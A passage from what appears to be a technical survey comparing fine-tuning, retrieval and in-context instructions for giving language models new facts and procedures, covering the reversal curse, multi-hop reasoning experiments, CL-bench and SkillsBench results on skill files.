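Even when a search finds the right source, the model may not use it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after February 2026, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. With web search, the models correctly answered 86% to 95% of the direct questions they attempted. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, scored only 23% without search.

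Many of the remaining errors occurred when a model relied on the short extracts in the search results. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive, Luna ran one search, opened no pages and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. Across all the models in the controlled tests, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

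Putting the page in the prompt reduced errors but did not always eliminate them. Google's gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was supplied. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 with the page supplied, down from 16.

To see why, Walters and colleagues tracked how strongly each layer of the network favored the old and the new club. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club ranked higher at first, but the old one overtook it in the final layers. The prompts in this experiment also stated the old club as a fact, so although the result looks like an old belief overriding new evidence, the model may have been choosing between two conflicting texts.

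### Number of facts, rate of change and frequency of use

For a few dozen facts, both methods can work well. The facts fit easily in a prompt, and fine-tuning can teach them if the training data consists of varied questions and answers. In-context provision is still simpler and doesn't risk damaging what the model already knows.

Retrieval works better than fine-tuning for thousands of facts or more, as long as the search is good. Fine-tuning becomes less reliable as the collection grows. Lin and colleagues found that recall of their original pages dropped substantially when they added up to 16 times as many other pages. Raising the learning rate and including more ordinary pretraining text in the training data fixed this, so they then trained a model on all of Wikipedia, using a trillion generated tokens. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7% to 24%. This matched the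 scores of models dozens of times larger, but was far below the 66% that the same method achieved on a small set of pages.

Retrieval is also the better choice for facts that change often. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists news and prices among the best uses for retrieval, along with tasks that require citations. Fine-tuning is better suited to stable facts, since each update requires more training, which could damage what the model already knows.

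Training can use less computation than retrieval, but only after a great many questions. In the first experiment by Lin and colleagues, the trained model did as well as the same model with the right page in context, so the computation each method uses can be roughly compared. The training data contained 4 billion words, or about 5.3 billion tokens. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so one pass over the data takes as much as reading about 16 billion tokens. If retrieval adds 4,000 tokens to each question, training starts to save computation after about 4 million questions, not counting the computation used to generate the data.

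## Drawing conclusions from new facts

A model that can recall a new fact may still be unable to draw conclusions from it. Researchers have mostly tested three kinds of inference:

- A reversal states a relation from the other side. If dogs are a type of mammal, then mammals include dogs.
- A syllogism combines two general statements into a third. If all dogs are mammals and all mammals are warm-blooded, then all dogs are warm-blooded.
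- A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge between the two facts, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a statement doesn't always produce a valid reversal. For example, swapping them in "dogs are a type of mammal" gives "mammals are a type of dog".

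Results also depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Unless otherwise stated, the models in the following experiments had to answer immediately.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They worded each of 30 facts in 30 ways, always putting the description before the name. The 175-billion-parameter model then gave the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name.

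Likewise, when the facts put the name first, the model never produced the right name from a description and gave it no higher probability than a random name. More training data didn't help, nor did including other facts in both orders. Yet models such as GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in their context.

Facts from pretraining showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is weaker, because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about individuals.

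Next-token training helps explain the failure, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Training on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but does nothing directly to make A more probable after B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on text both forward and in reverse, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversals. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, found that models trained from scratch on networks of related facts could infer reversals they hadn't seen. The failure seems to depend on how a model has learned to represent relations.

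### Reasoning about invented words

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and in-context provision directly, mainly using Gemini 1.5 Flash. They replaced real words with nonsense so that the model couldn't draw on what it had learned in pretraining. Their largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Dogs might be "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". A model that learns that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony.

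One smaller dataset contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and another contained 69 syllogisms. Lampinen and colleagues also reused the invented celebrities from the reversal curse experiments.

The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a dataset or put the dataset in its context. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in its context, because the model got worse as the context grew. They then checked whether the model gave the correct statement a higher probability than several incorrect ones. In the 110-category tests, the incorrect statements were true of something else in the dataset, so the model couldn't rule them out by their wording.

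| Test | After fine-tuning | With the material in context |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals about celebrities | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| Reversed comparisons of nonsense words | Worse | Better, by a smaller margin |
| Separate syllogisms | Somewhat above chance | Much better |
| Reversals within the 110 categories | Somewhat above chance | Better |
| Syllogisms within the 110 categories | Worse | Better |
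| Categories with only one stated fact | Poor | Hardly better |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model did worse than guessing. It always favored names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the question.

The partial success with reversals inside the larger dataset suggests that the reversal curse is most severe for isolated facts, such as a single sentence about a person. Suppose the model has to judge whether eagles are a type of bird after training on text that states that birds include eagles. If the text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model has another way to connect eagles with birds.

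The model did poorly with both in-context provision and fine-tuning when a category appeared in only one statement. That statement placed the category within a broader one, and the model had to infer everything else. The ordinary syllogism tests offered more clues about each category, which may explain some of the better results there.

On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the material in context than after fine-tuning. The advantage of context therefore depends on how well a model can use it. When Lampinen and colleagues gave the celebrities nonsense names, the in-context score fell substantially, so their other tests with nonsense words may understate how much context helps with real material.

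A preliminary test with an invented mathematical procedure gave broadly similar results. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn in context.

### Facts that a model can recall but not combine

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on obscure facts from biomedical and academic databases. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of questions about these facts. Dai and colleagues then tested two ways of combining them:

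- A chaining question requires using the answer from one fact to look up another. The training data might state that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses.
- An intersection question asks what two things have in common. The training data might state that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin, and that it also carries propiolactone. The test question asks which protein carries both.

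They describe the difference between knowing facts and using them in two ways. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy at the end of training:

ΔA = accuracy on the trained facts − accuracy on the test questions

The time lag is the number of extra passes through the training data that a model needs before it can use the facts:

ΔT = T(use) − T(recall)

Here T(recall) is the first pass after which the model can recall the facts. T(use) is the first of ten consecutive passes after each of which it answers the test question correctly. The time lag excludes questions that the model never learns to answer.

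In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for six Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on 1,000 facts at once. After 50 passes, the models recalled 97.4% to 99.8% of the facts but correctly answered only 4.6% to 18.2% of the chaining questions. They correctly answered 77% to 98% of the intersection questions, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because the answer to an intersection question is also the answer to the training questions behind it. For example, a model can output "ALB" after recalling just one of the two facts.

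Neither larger models nor smaller sets of facts solved the problem. With Qwen2.5-3B, chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% whenever the training set contained at least 100 facts. Dai and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model for each question, using only the facts that question required. Chaining accuracy was then 30% to 33% with adapters and at most 61% with full fine-tuning, although the scoring was more lenient. When adapters succeeded, they typically needed about five or six more training passes after memorizing the facts.

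### Testing where the information is

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates an internal state for every token. Dai and colleagues used a technique they call self-patching to check whether the information needed for a chaining question was already somewhere in the stack. For the embryo question, it works like this:

1. Give the fine-tuned model the question, and record its internal state for the word "embryo" at one layer, the source.
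2. Give it the same question again, but at another layer, the target, replace the state for "embryo" with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish processing the question, and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

Self-patching only moves information that the model has already computed. If self-patching turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model probably had the necessary information, but in a layer where it couldn't use it.

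The most effective source layers were near the beginning or end, and the best target layers were in the middle. Dai and colleagues therefore think that fine-tuning stores new facts where they support direct recall, but not in the middle layers, which combine facts.

They also repeated the procedure throughout training. Layer pairs that produced the right answer began to appear around the time the model memorized the facts. In successful runs, more and more pairs worked until the model could answer without patching. In other runs this progress stopped early. Dai and colleagues think this is because the loss on memorized facts is too small to change the weights much further.

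The table shows the results for biomedical facts.

| Model | Recall | Chaining | Chaining with self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.3% | 12.6% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |

The last column is an upper bound, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. Choosing that pair requires knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there were 1,296 possible pairs for each question.

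As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted states from unrelated questions, which raised that model's score only from 11.4% to 18.4%. This suggests that random disturbance doesn't explain most of the improvement. But they tried each layer only once in the control, which gave it just 36 chances per question, so the comparison exaggerates the benefit of using the right state.

Dai and colleagues then tried to fix the problem in training by adding a loss term that makes the state halfway up the stack more similar to the model's own state three quarters of the way up. This raised chaining accuracy from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B, with little effect on recall. These gains support their explanation but are small compared with what self-patching recovered.

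### Wrong layer or wrong form

An earlier experiment suggests that storing facts in suitable layers isn't enough for a model to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained only the lower layers on the first fact in each pair and only higher layers on the second, so that the model could look them up in the right order. It still couldn't answer questions such as where Russ's spouse was born.

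Balesni and colleagues suggested that the problem might be how the model represents the bridge. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but it needs "Hay" as an input to look up the second fact.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested this idea with questions that required combining facts, only one of which was new. For example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and has to name the head of state of that person's country. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion weights recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only 30% of these questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the equivalent questions about the original facts.

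Shi then examined the model's internal state at the phrase that stands for the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of". After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's state resembled the new answer more than the old one on only 38% of the questions. Shi replaced this state with the one the original model produces when it reads the new answer in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan". On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. Because the replacement gives the model the bridge, the improvement shows that the model can do the second step, but not that it had the new fact in usable form.

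Training the models to produce this state themselves raised accuracy on the main questions to between 62% and 71%. The training fix from Dai and colleagues scored 11% to 25% on the same questions, worse than plain fine-tuning. Shi's explanation therefore fits better when one of the facts is already familiar. But unlike Dai and colleagues, Shi didn't test questions that combine two new facts, and the main experiment used a separate adapter for each case.

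When both facts are in context, the model can attend to them directly and doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this is why combining facts is easier in context.

### When trained models do combine facts

Models can sometimes draw conclusions from fine-tuned knowledge, so it isn't always stuck in a layer or form that only allows direct recall. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and cities identified only by labels such as "City 50337". One distance isn't enough to identify a city, but the training data contained about 5,000 examples for each unknown city. Afterwards, the model correctly named the unknown city 56% of the time. When asked to pick out a typical food of the place, it gave the right answer an average probability of 57% against alternatives from neighboring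 countries.

In another experiment, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions, such as dividing by three and rounding down. It could often write a definition of the function, and it could work backwards from an output to an input without training in that direction. Treutlein and colleagues think the reversal curse didn't apply because the model could already invert simple functions.

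Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on these tasks, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found. But Treutlein and colleagues chose tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning could do, gave the model at most 200 examples in context, and didn't let it reason about them in writing. In-context results improved with GPT-4 in preliminary tests.

The successful inferences mostly linked new information to something the model already knew, such as Paris or a familiar function. Combining two newly learned functions was much harder. When the model had to apply one to the result of the other, it scored only 6 percentage points above the baseline, even though it had practiced such combinations with other functions.

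Balesni and colleagues found the same difference with ordinary facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts in separate documents and included worked examples of combining other pairs. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them. Llama 3 8B did better in three other situations:

- When both facts appeared in the same training document, its accuracy was above zero.
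- When both facts were in the prompt, it could also combine some of them.
- When one fact was new and the other came from pretraining, it answered about 20% of the questions.

Facts from pretraining are easier to combine, possibly because they already appeared in combination during pretraining. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on facts about people but included only some of those people in texts that combined facts. The models learned to answer new multi-hop questions about these people but not about the others, even with 97% accuracy on single facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that models succeed only when the second step follows patterns from training.

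But even facts from pretraining are harder to combine than facts in context. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open-weight models on chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database. The in-context test used invented names for every person and thing and included 16 irrelevant chains. Three leading models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined two facts correctly 100% of the time in context. From memory, they scored between 37% and 64%, although they could recall each fact individually. With four facts, no model scored above 12% from memory, while Kimi still scored 81% in context.

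The format of the information matters too. Detkov and colleagues gave models a list of links among 50 to 60 arbitrary labels. The models could almost always name a direct neighbor of a given label, but could name a label exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Putting facts in context therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

Some models are getting better at combining facts from memory. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. These models learned the facts in pretraining, so the results don't show how well they could combine facts learned in fine-tuning.

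### Reasoning before answering

Writing out the reasoning should help with multi-hop questions, because it puts the bridge in the context. A model can write that the embryo expresses IGFBP3, then use that text to look up the drug. Balesni and colleagues trained models on examples of this approach, and the models could then combine pairs of new facts that they had never combined correctly when answering immediately.

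But the model has to first recall each fact correctly. *Omanic* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning helps only when a model knows enough of the relevant facts.

Prompting the models to reason didn't close the gap in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to 39.0%, and the smaller models improved less. Qwen2.5-7B's intersection accuracy fell from 77.4% to 39.8%. Some of that drop may be due to formatting, since the researchers counted any response without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

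Training a model to reason about what it has memorized can work much better. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on articles about invented categories, similar to those Lampinen and colleagues had used. They then gave it examples of how to recall and combine relevant facts, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as one with the whole dataset in context.

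The improvement carried over to a second set of invented categories, which the model had learned through fine-tuning but hadn't practiced reasoning about. The model had therefore learned a general way of using its knowledge. But Chaudhry and colleagues didn't use Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary reasoning as a baseline, so they don't show whether a standard reasoning model could do this without the extra training.

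Reversals remained difficult when the model couldn't use other facts to work out the answer. On the celebrity test, the trained model scored well below the in-context result, though it did better than plain fine-tuning, which failed even with 16 attempts per question. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, the trained model listed people it remembered and recalled each one's description until it found a match. This works because each step uses the direction the model learned in training, from name to description. But the model has to list the right name, and it sometimes misremembers a description. Chaudhry and colleagues had trained the model to produce names from a list of only 120, and this search would be much less practical among the millions of names in a large database.

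## Learning a procedure

A model can infer a procedure's rules from worked examples or learn them from written instructions. Lampinen and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context provision on an invented procedure, but only with worked examples. The larger tests of written instructions compare models that have the instructions in context with models that don't, so they show how much having the instructions in context helps, but not whether fine-tuning would help more.

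### Working out the rules from examples

Lampinen and colleagues called their invented procedure the derivatoid. It turns one mathematical expression into another, much as taking a derivative does, but it follows different rules. Here are some of them, where du and dv stand for the derivatoids of u and v:

| Expression | Derivatoid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| bˣ | xᵇ | 64ˣ becomes x⁶⁴ |
| c · xᵉ | (c + e) · xᵉ⁺² | 3x⁴ becomes 7x⁶ |
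| Logarithm of x | The same logarithm, written twice | log₃₉(x) becomes log₃₉ log₃₉(x) |
| sin(x) | meep(x) | |
| u × v | v × u + du × dv | See below |

To find the derivatoid of log₃₉(x) × 64ˣ, start with the two factors. The derivatoid of log₃₉(x) is log₃₉ log₃₉(x), and the derivatoid of 64ˣ is x⁶⁴. The multiplication rule then swaps the original factors and adds the product of the two derivatoids:

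64ˣ × log₃₉(x) + log₃₉ log₃₉(x) × x⁶⁴

The model received expressions paired with their derivatoids, either in its context or as training data, but never the rules. The test combined familiar functions in new ways. For instance, a model might be given examples of exponentials multiplied by polynomials and logarithms multiplied by sines, and then have to transform an exponential multiplied by a logarithm.

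With few examples, the model generally did better when they were in its context than when it was fine-tuned on them. Its in-context score hardly changed as the number of examples grew, while its score after fine-tuning kept improving. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' results on invented grammars, where the advantage of fine-tuning also grew with the number of examples.

Models did about as well on new combinations of functions as on familiar ones. This looks much better than the results for chaining memorized facts, but the task is easier in one respect, because both functions appear in the question and the model doesn't have to recall an unstated link between them.

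Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary. They report scores only for products, and they trained on three datasets for each number of examples. They scored answers by how much of the correct text appeared in the right order, so an answer with one wrong exponent could still score well. They also chose the learning rate and stopping point using extra derivatoid examples that they didn't include in the reported number of examples. This helps fine-tuning most when the reported number is only four or eight, so the advantage of context at that scale may be larger than they measured.

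Fine-tuning on eight examples worked better when each training answer began by naming the kinds of function involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. The benefit was smaller with four examples. Neither naming the functions after the answer nor adding random statements about mathematics produced the same improvement. Naming the functions first probably helps because the fine-tuned model also does this at test time, which puts a useful intermediate step in its context.

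### Following a manual the model has never seen

Someone who wants a model to follow a procedure usually has the rules in writing. In February 2026, Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University and the Chinese technology company Tencent released CL-bench, a benchmark that tests how well models can use such material. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from relying on pretraining, the experts invented material, altered real material or chose obscure sources. One context, for example, sets out the legal system of a fictional country.

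In 471 of the tasks, the model has to carry out a procedure, such as diagnosing a fault from a product manual or organizing a conference according to a set workflow. In others, it has to use specialist knowledge, follow formal rules such as those of a new game, or work out a law from experimental data. The input averages about 10,400 tokens.

*ContextGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the contexts. Dou and colleagues tested ten models on all the tasks with the contexts. GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7%, while the models averaged 17.2%.

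| Kind of task | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Formal rules | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Laws and patterns in data, and simulations | 18.1% | 11.7% |

Models did worse at working out a law from data than at applying rules stated in the context. But the contexts with data or simulations were also about twice as long as those with procedures, and scores fell as the input grew.

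By May 2026, GPT-5.4 had raised the best score to 27.9%, as Doroshenko reported in a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%, up from 15.8% for Gemini 3 Pro in February. Newer models have since replaced both models, so the May scores may understate what models can now do.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Each task has a checklist averaging 16.6 requirements (20.1 for procedure tasks), and a model must meet all of them to get any credit. If a model met each of 17 independent requirements 92% of the time, it would meet all of them 24% of the time. A model that scores 24% may therefore still get most of a procedure right.

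Strict marking also affects the score models get without context. Without the manual, a model lacks the prescribed format and wording, so it might fail a task even if it has learned a sound method. The 0.9% result shows that models need the context to pass, but not that they lack every skill the tasks require.

Dou and colleagues found that models often had the right information but didn't use it properly. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failed answers, misapplied something in 62% and broke formatting rules in 35%. Many answers had more than one of these errors. More reasoning helped only slightly, raising GPT-5.1's overall score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

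In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones in its context. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material and insisted on a command that would skip the safety checks. The documentation contained no such command, and the model correctly refused to use it. But its alternative plan left out the documented step for requesting airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. The model met only two of the task's four requirements, even though the documentation was available to it throughout.

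### Skill files written by experts

Skill files are now a common way to give agents written procedures. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million of them in public and commercial collections. The main instructions in the median file are about 1,200 tokens long.

To measure how much these files help, Li and colleagues used 87 tasks from eight fields. They estimate that 81 would take a human specialist more than an hour. An agent works on each task in an isolated computing environment, and a program checks the result. The agent gets either no skill files or a set that experts wrote for that general kind of work. Li and colleagues rejected files that revealed the answer to a specific task, and the task instructions don't tell the agent which files to use.

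The June 2026 revision covers 18 configurations. Each combines a model with a harness, the software that connects the model to tools and files. With expert files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every configuration improved, but the gains varied widely. The table shows eight of the configurations.

| Model and harness | Without files | With expert files | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
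| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| GLM 5.1, OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7, OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

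Good instructions can sometimes make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 with files did slightly better than GLM 5.1 without them. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the most room to improve and gained the least, so a model also needs enough ability to follow the instructions. The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code but 11.1 in OpenHands.

Gains also varied by field:

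| Field | Without files | With expert files | Gain in points | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 14 |
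| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 8 |

Li and colleagues think the largest gains came in fields whose specialized procedures are rare in pretraining data. Software and mathematics are common in that data, which might explain their smaller gains. However, the exact ranking of fields means little because each field had so few tasks.

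The average gain probably overstates how much a skill file would help with an ordinary task, because Li and colleagues excluded tasks from the benchmark when the files made no measurable difference. They also didn't test files of irrelevant text, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the instructions themselves.

More documentation sometimes helped less. Agents gained 19.0 points on tasks with two or three skill files, but only 10.1 on tasks with four or more. Short and medium-length files added about 20 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files. Some files had led the agent to an unnecessarily elaborate method, or away from a better one it would have chosen itself.

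### Organizing steps or supplying facts

A skill file could help by telling the model something it doesn't know, or by organizing steps it can already carry out, which would be a form of elicitation. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) investigates which is more common.

One study tested GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks from SkillsBench and two sets of command-line tasks. In each run, the agent received either no extra help, cleaned-up records of earlier attempts at the task, or a skill file distilled from those records. Across 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 59.1% of the time without help, 55.9% with the records and 61.9% with the skill files. The records often included failed attempts and irrelevant detail, and agents that received them ran out of time more often.

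A language model then judged how each file had affected the agent's work. In 65.7% of cases, the file had mainly given the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks. In 4.5% of cases, it had mainly supplied knowledge the agent lacked.

The changes in the agents' mistakes support this explanation. Failures to set up the computing environment fell from 5.3% of runs without help to 0.2% with skill files, and wrongly formatted output fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the underlying algorithm barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.4%. Agents with skill files also had a new problem, misapplying or ignoring the files' guidance in 10% of runs.

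But the 4.5% figure is weak evidence about skill files written by experts. Jiang and colleagues' files came from agents' own attempts, so they had little chance to include facts that an agent couldn't discover for itself, whereas an expert can add such facts. In SkillsBench, expert files raised the pass rate on an intrusion-detection task from zero to 81.5%. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that the helpful content included well-chosen default settings, standard data sources and quirks in the data. Much of that content is information, although it appears in a document about procedure.

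The judgments about why files helped are also less certain than the success rates. A human annotator checked the study's descriptions of agent behavior and how it grouped them, but the reported check doesn't cover the judgments behind the 65.7% and 4.5% figures.

### Skill files written by models

Li and colleagues also asked three agents to write their own skill files before starting each task. All three did worse than with no files. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.1 points, GPT-5.5 lost 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11.5, although each had gained at least 18 points from expert files. Sometimes the agent never found the file it had written. In other cases, it wrote the file instead of working on the task, or confidently wrote down mistakes. The losses therefore don't measure the quality of the files alone.

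Model-written files can help when the model has something useful to base them on. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of successful attempts behind each file, using a selection of SkillsBench tasks:

| Basis for the skill file | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| Five successful attempts | 72.5% | 74.3% |
| Five failed attempts | 45.0% | 41.0% |

The attempts were at the same task the agent then had to solve, so a file based on five successes may be close to an answer key. SkillsBench's expert files had to cover a wider class of problems. The large gains in the table therefore show that a model can record a successful method and reuse it, but not that the method would work on new tasks.

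Labelling the attempts as successes or failures also mattered. On one set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 74.6% success rate when given files written from three successes and two failures with labels. Without the labels, the rate was 40.0%, lower than the 50.0% it achieved with no file.

Skills can also come from new documents. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a system that turns CL-bench's contexts into skill files. These files raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score without them. The files drew only on material already in GPT-4.1's context, so the gain shows the value of organizing that material better. Such gains are hard to get, however. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods for helping models use CL-bench's contexts did little better than giving them the full text.

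### No clear gain in security exercises

Chacko, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, found no statistically significant benefit from written procedures in cybersecurity exercises. They reanalyzed 180 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 challenges, each hiding a code in a deliberately vulnerable system. The agent had the same tools in every run, but the documentation it received varied from about 600 to 36,000 tokens.

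| Documentation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tools only | 77.8% |
| Lessons from earlier sessions | 82.2% |
| Structured procedures | 84.4% |
| Everything | 86.7% |

The success rate rose with each step, but with only 45 runs per condition, differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.71). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the full documentation ran from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6. That range includes SkillsBench's average gain, so the two results don't conflict.

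The high starting score leaves little room for improvement. Li and colleagues adjust for this by also reporting the normalized gain, which is the share of remaining failures that the files eliminate:

g = (pass rate with files − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

The average normalized gain in SkillsBench is 25.5%. In the security exercises, the full documentation added 8.9 of a possible 22.2 points, a normalized gain of 40%. This estimate is higher than the SkillsBench average but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

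Chacko and colleagues acknowledge that the high starting score might explain their result, but they also propose that the agent didn't need written guidance because its tools gave quick and precise feedback that let it correct its mistakes. They haven't tested this by making the feedback worse. The exercises also differed from normal use of skill files because the agent received all its documentation at the start and couldn't open only the parts it needed. Testing one model on 15 challenges provides too little evidence to conclude that skill files don't help with security work, especially as they raised scores on SkillsBench's seven cybersecurity tasks by 18.9 points.

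### What a matched test would require

Li and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model for each field is expensive and makes it less general, but they included no fine-tuned models in SkillsBench, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would work better or worse than skill files. CL-bench doesn't show this either, because its results are for ten standard models. A model trained on the SkillsBench files might score below 33.9% because training damaged its other abilities, or above 50.5% because it followed the procedures more reliably.

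A matched test would train a model on the same expert files, then run it on the same 87 tasks without the files. The scripts would need separate treatment because an agent can run a script without understanding it, whereas a model trained on the script would have to reproduce it from memory. Researchers could leave the scripts available to both models or take them away from both. The test would have to leave out models that outside customers can't fine-tune, such as Claude Opus 4.7.

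The form of the training data would also affect the result. Models trained on plain documents can often recall the text but not use it, so training on the instructions alone might produce a model that can recite a procedure but not follow it. Worked examples would probably be more effective, as the derivatoid results suggest, but they contain decisions and corrections that the instructions leave out. If only the fine-tuned model received examples, the models being compared would differ in what information they received as well as how they received it. The same problem arises in methods for training skill files into a model's weights.

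Starting with a skill file is the cheaper option today. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price, reading a median file costs about one cent. Fine-tuning is more plausible when an organization has many worked examples and uses the procedure constantly, but neither SkillsBench nor CL-bench can show how many examples it would need.

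## Learning to use a tool

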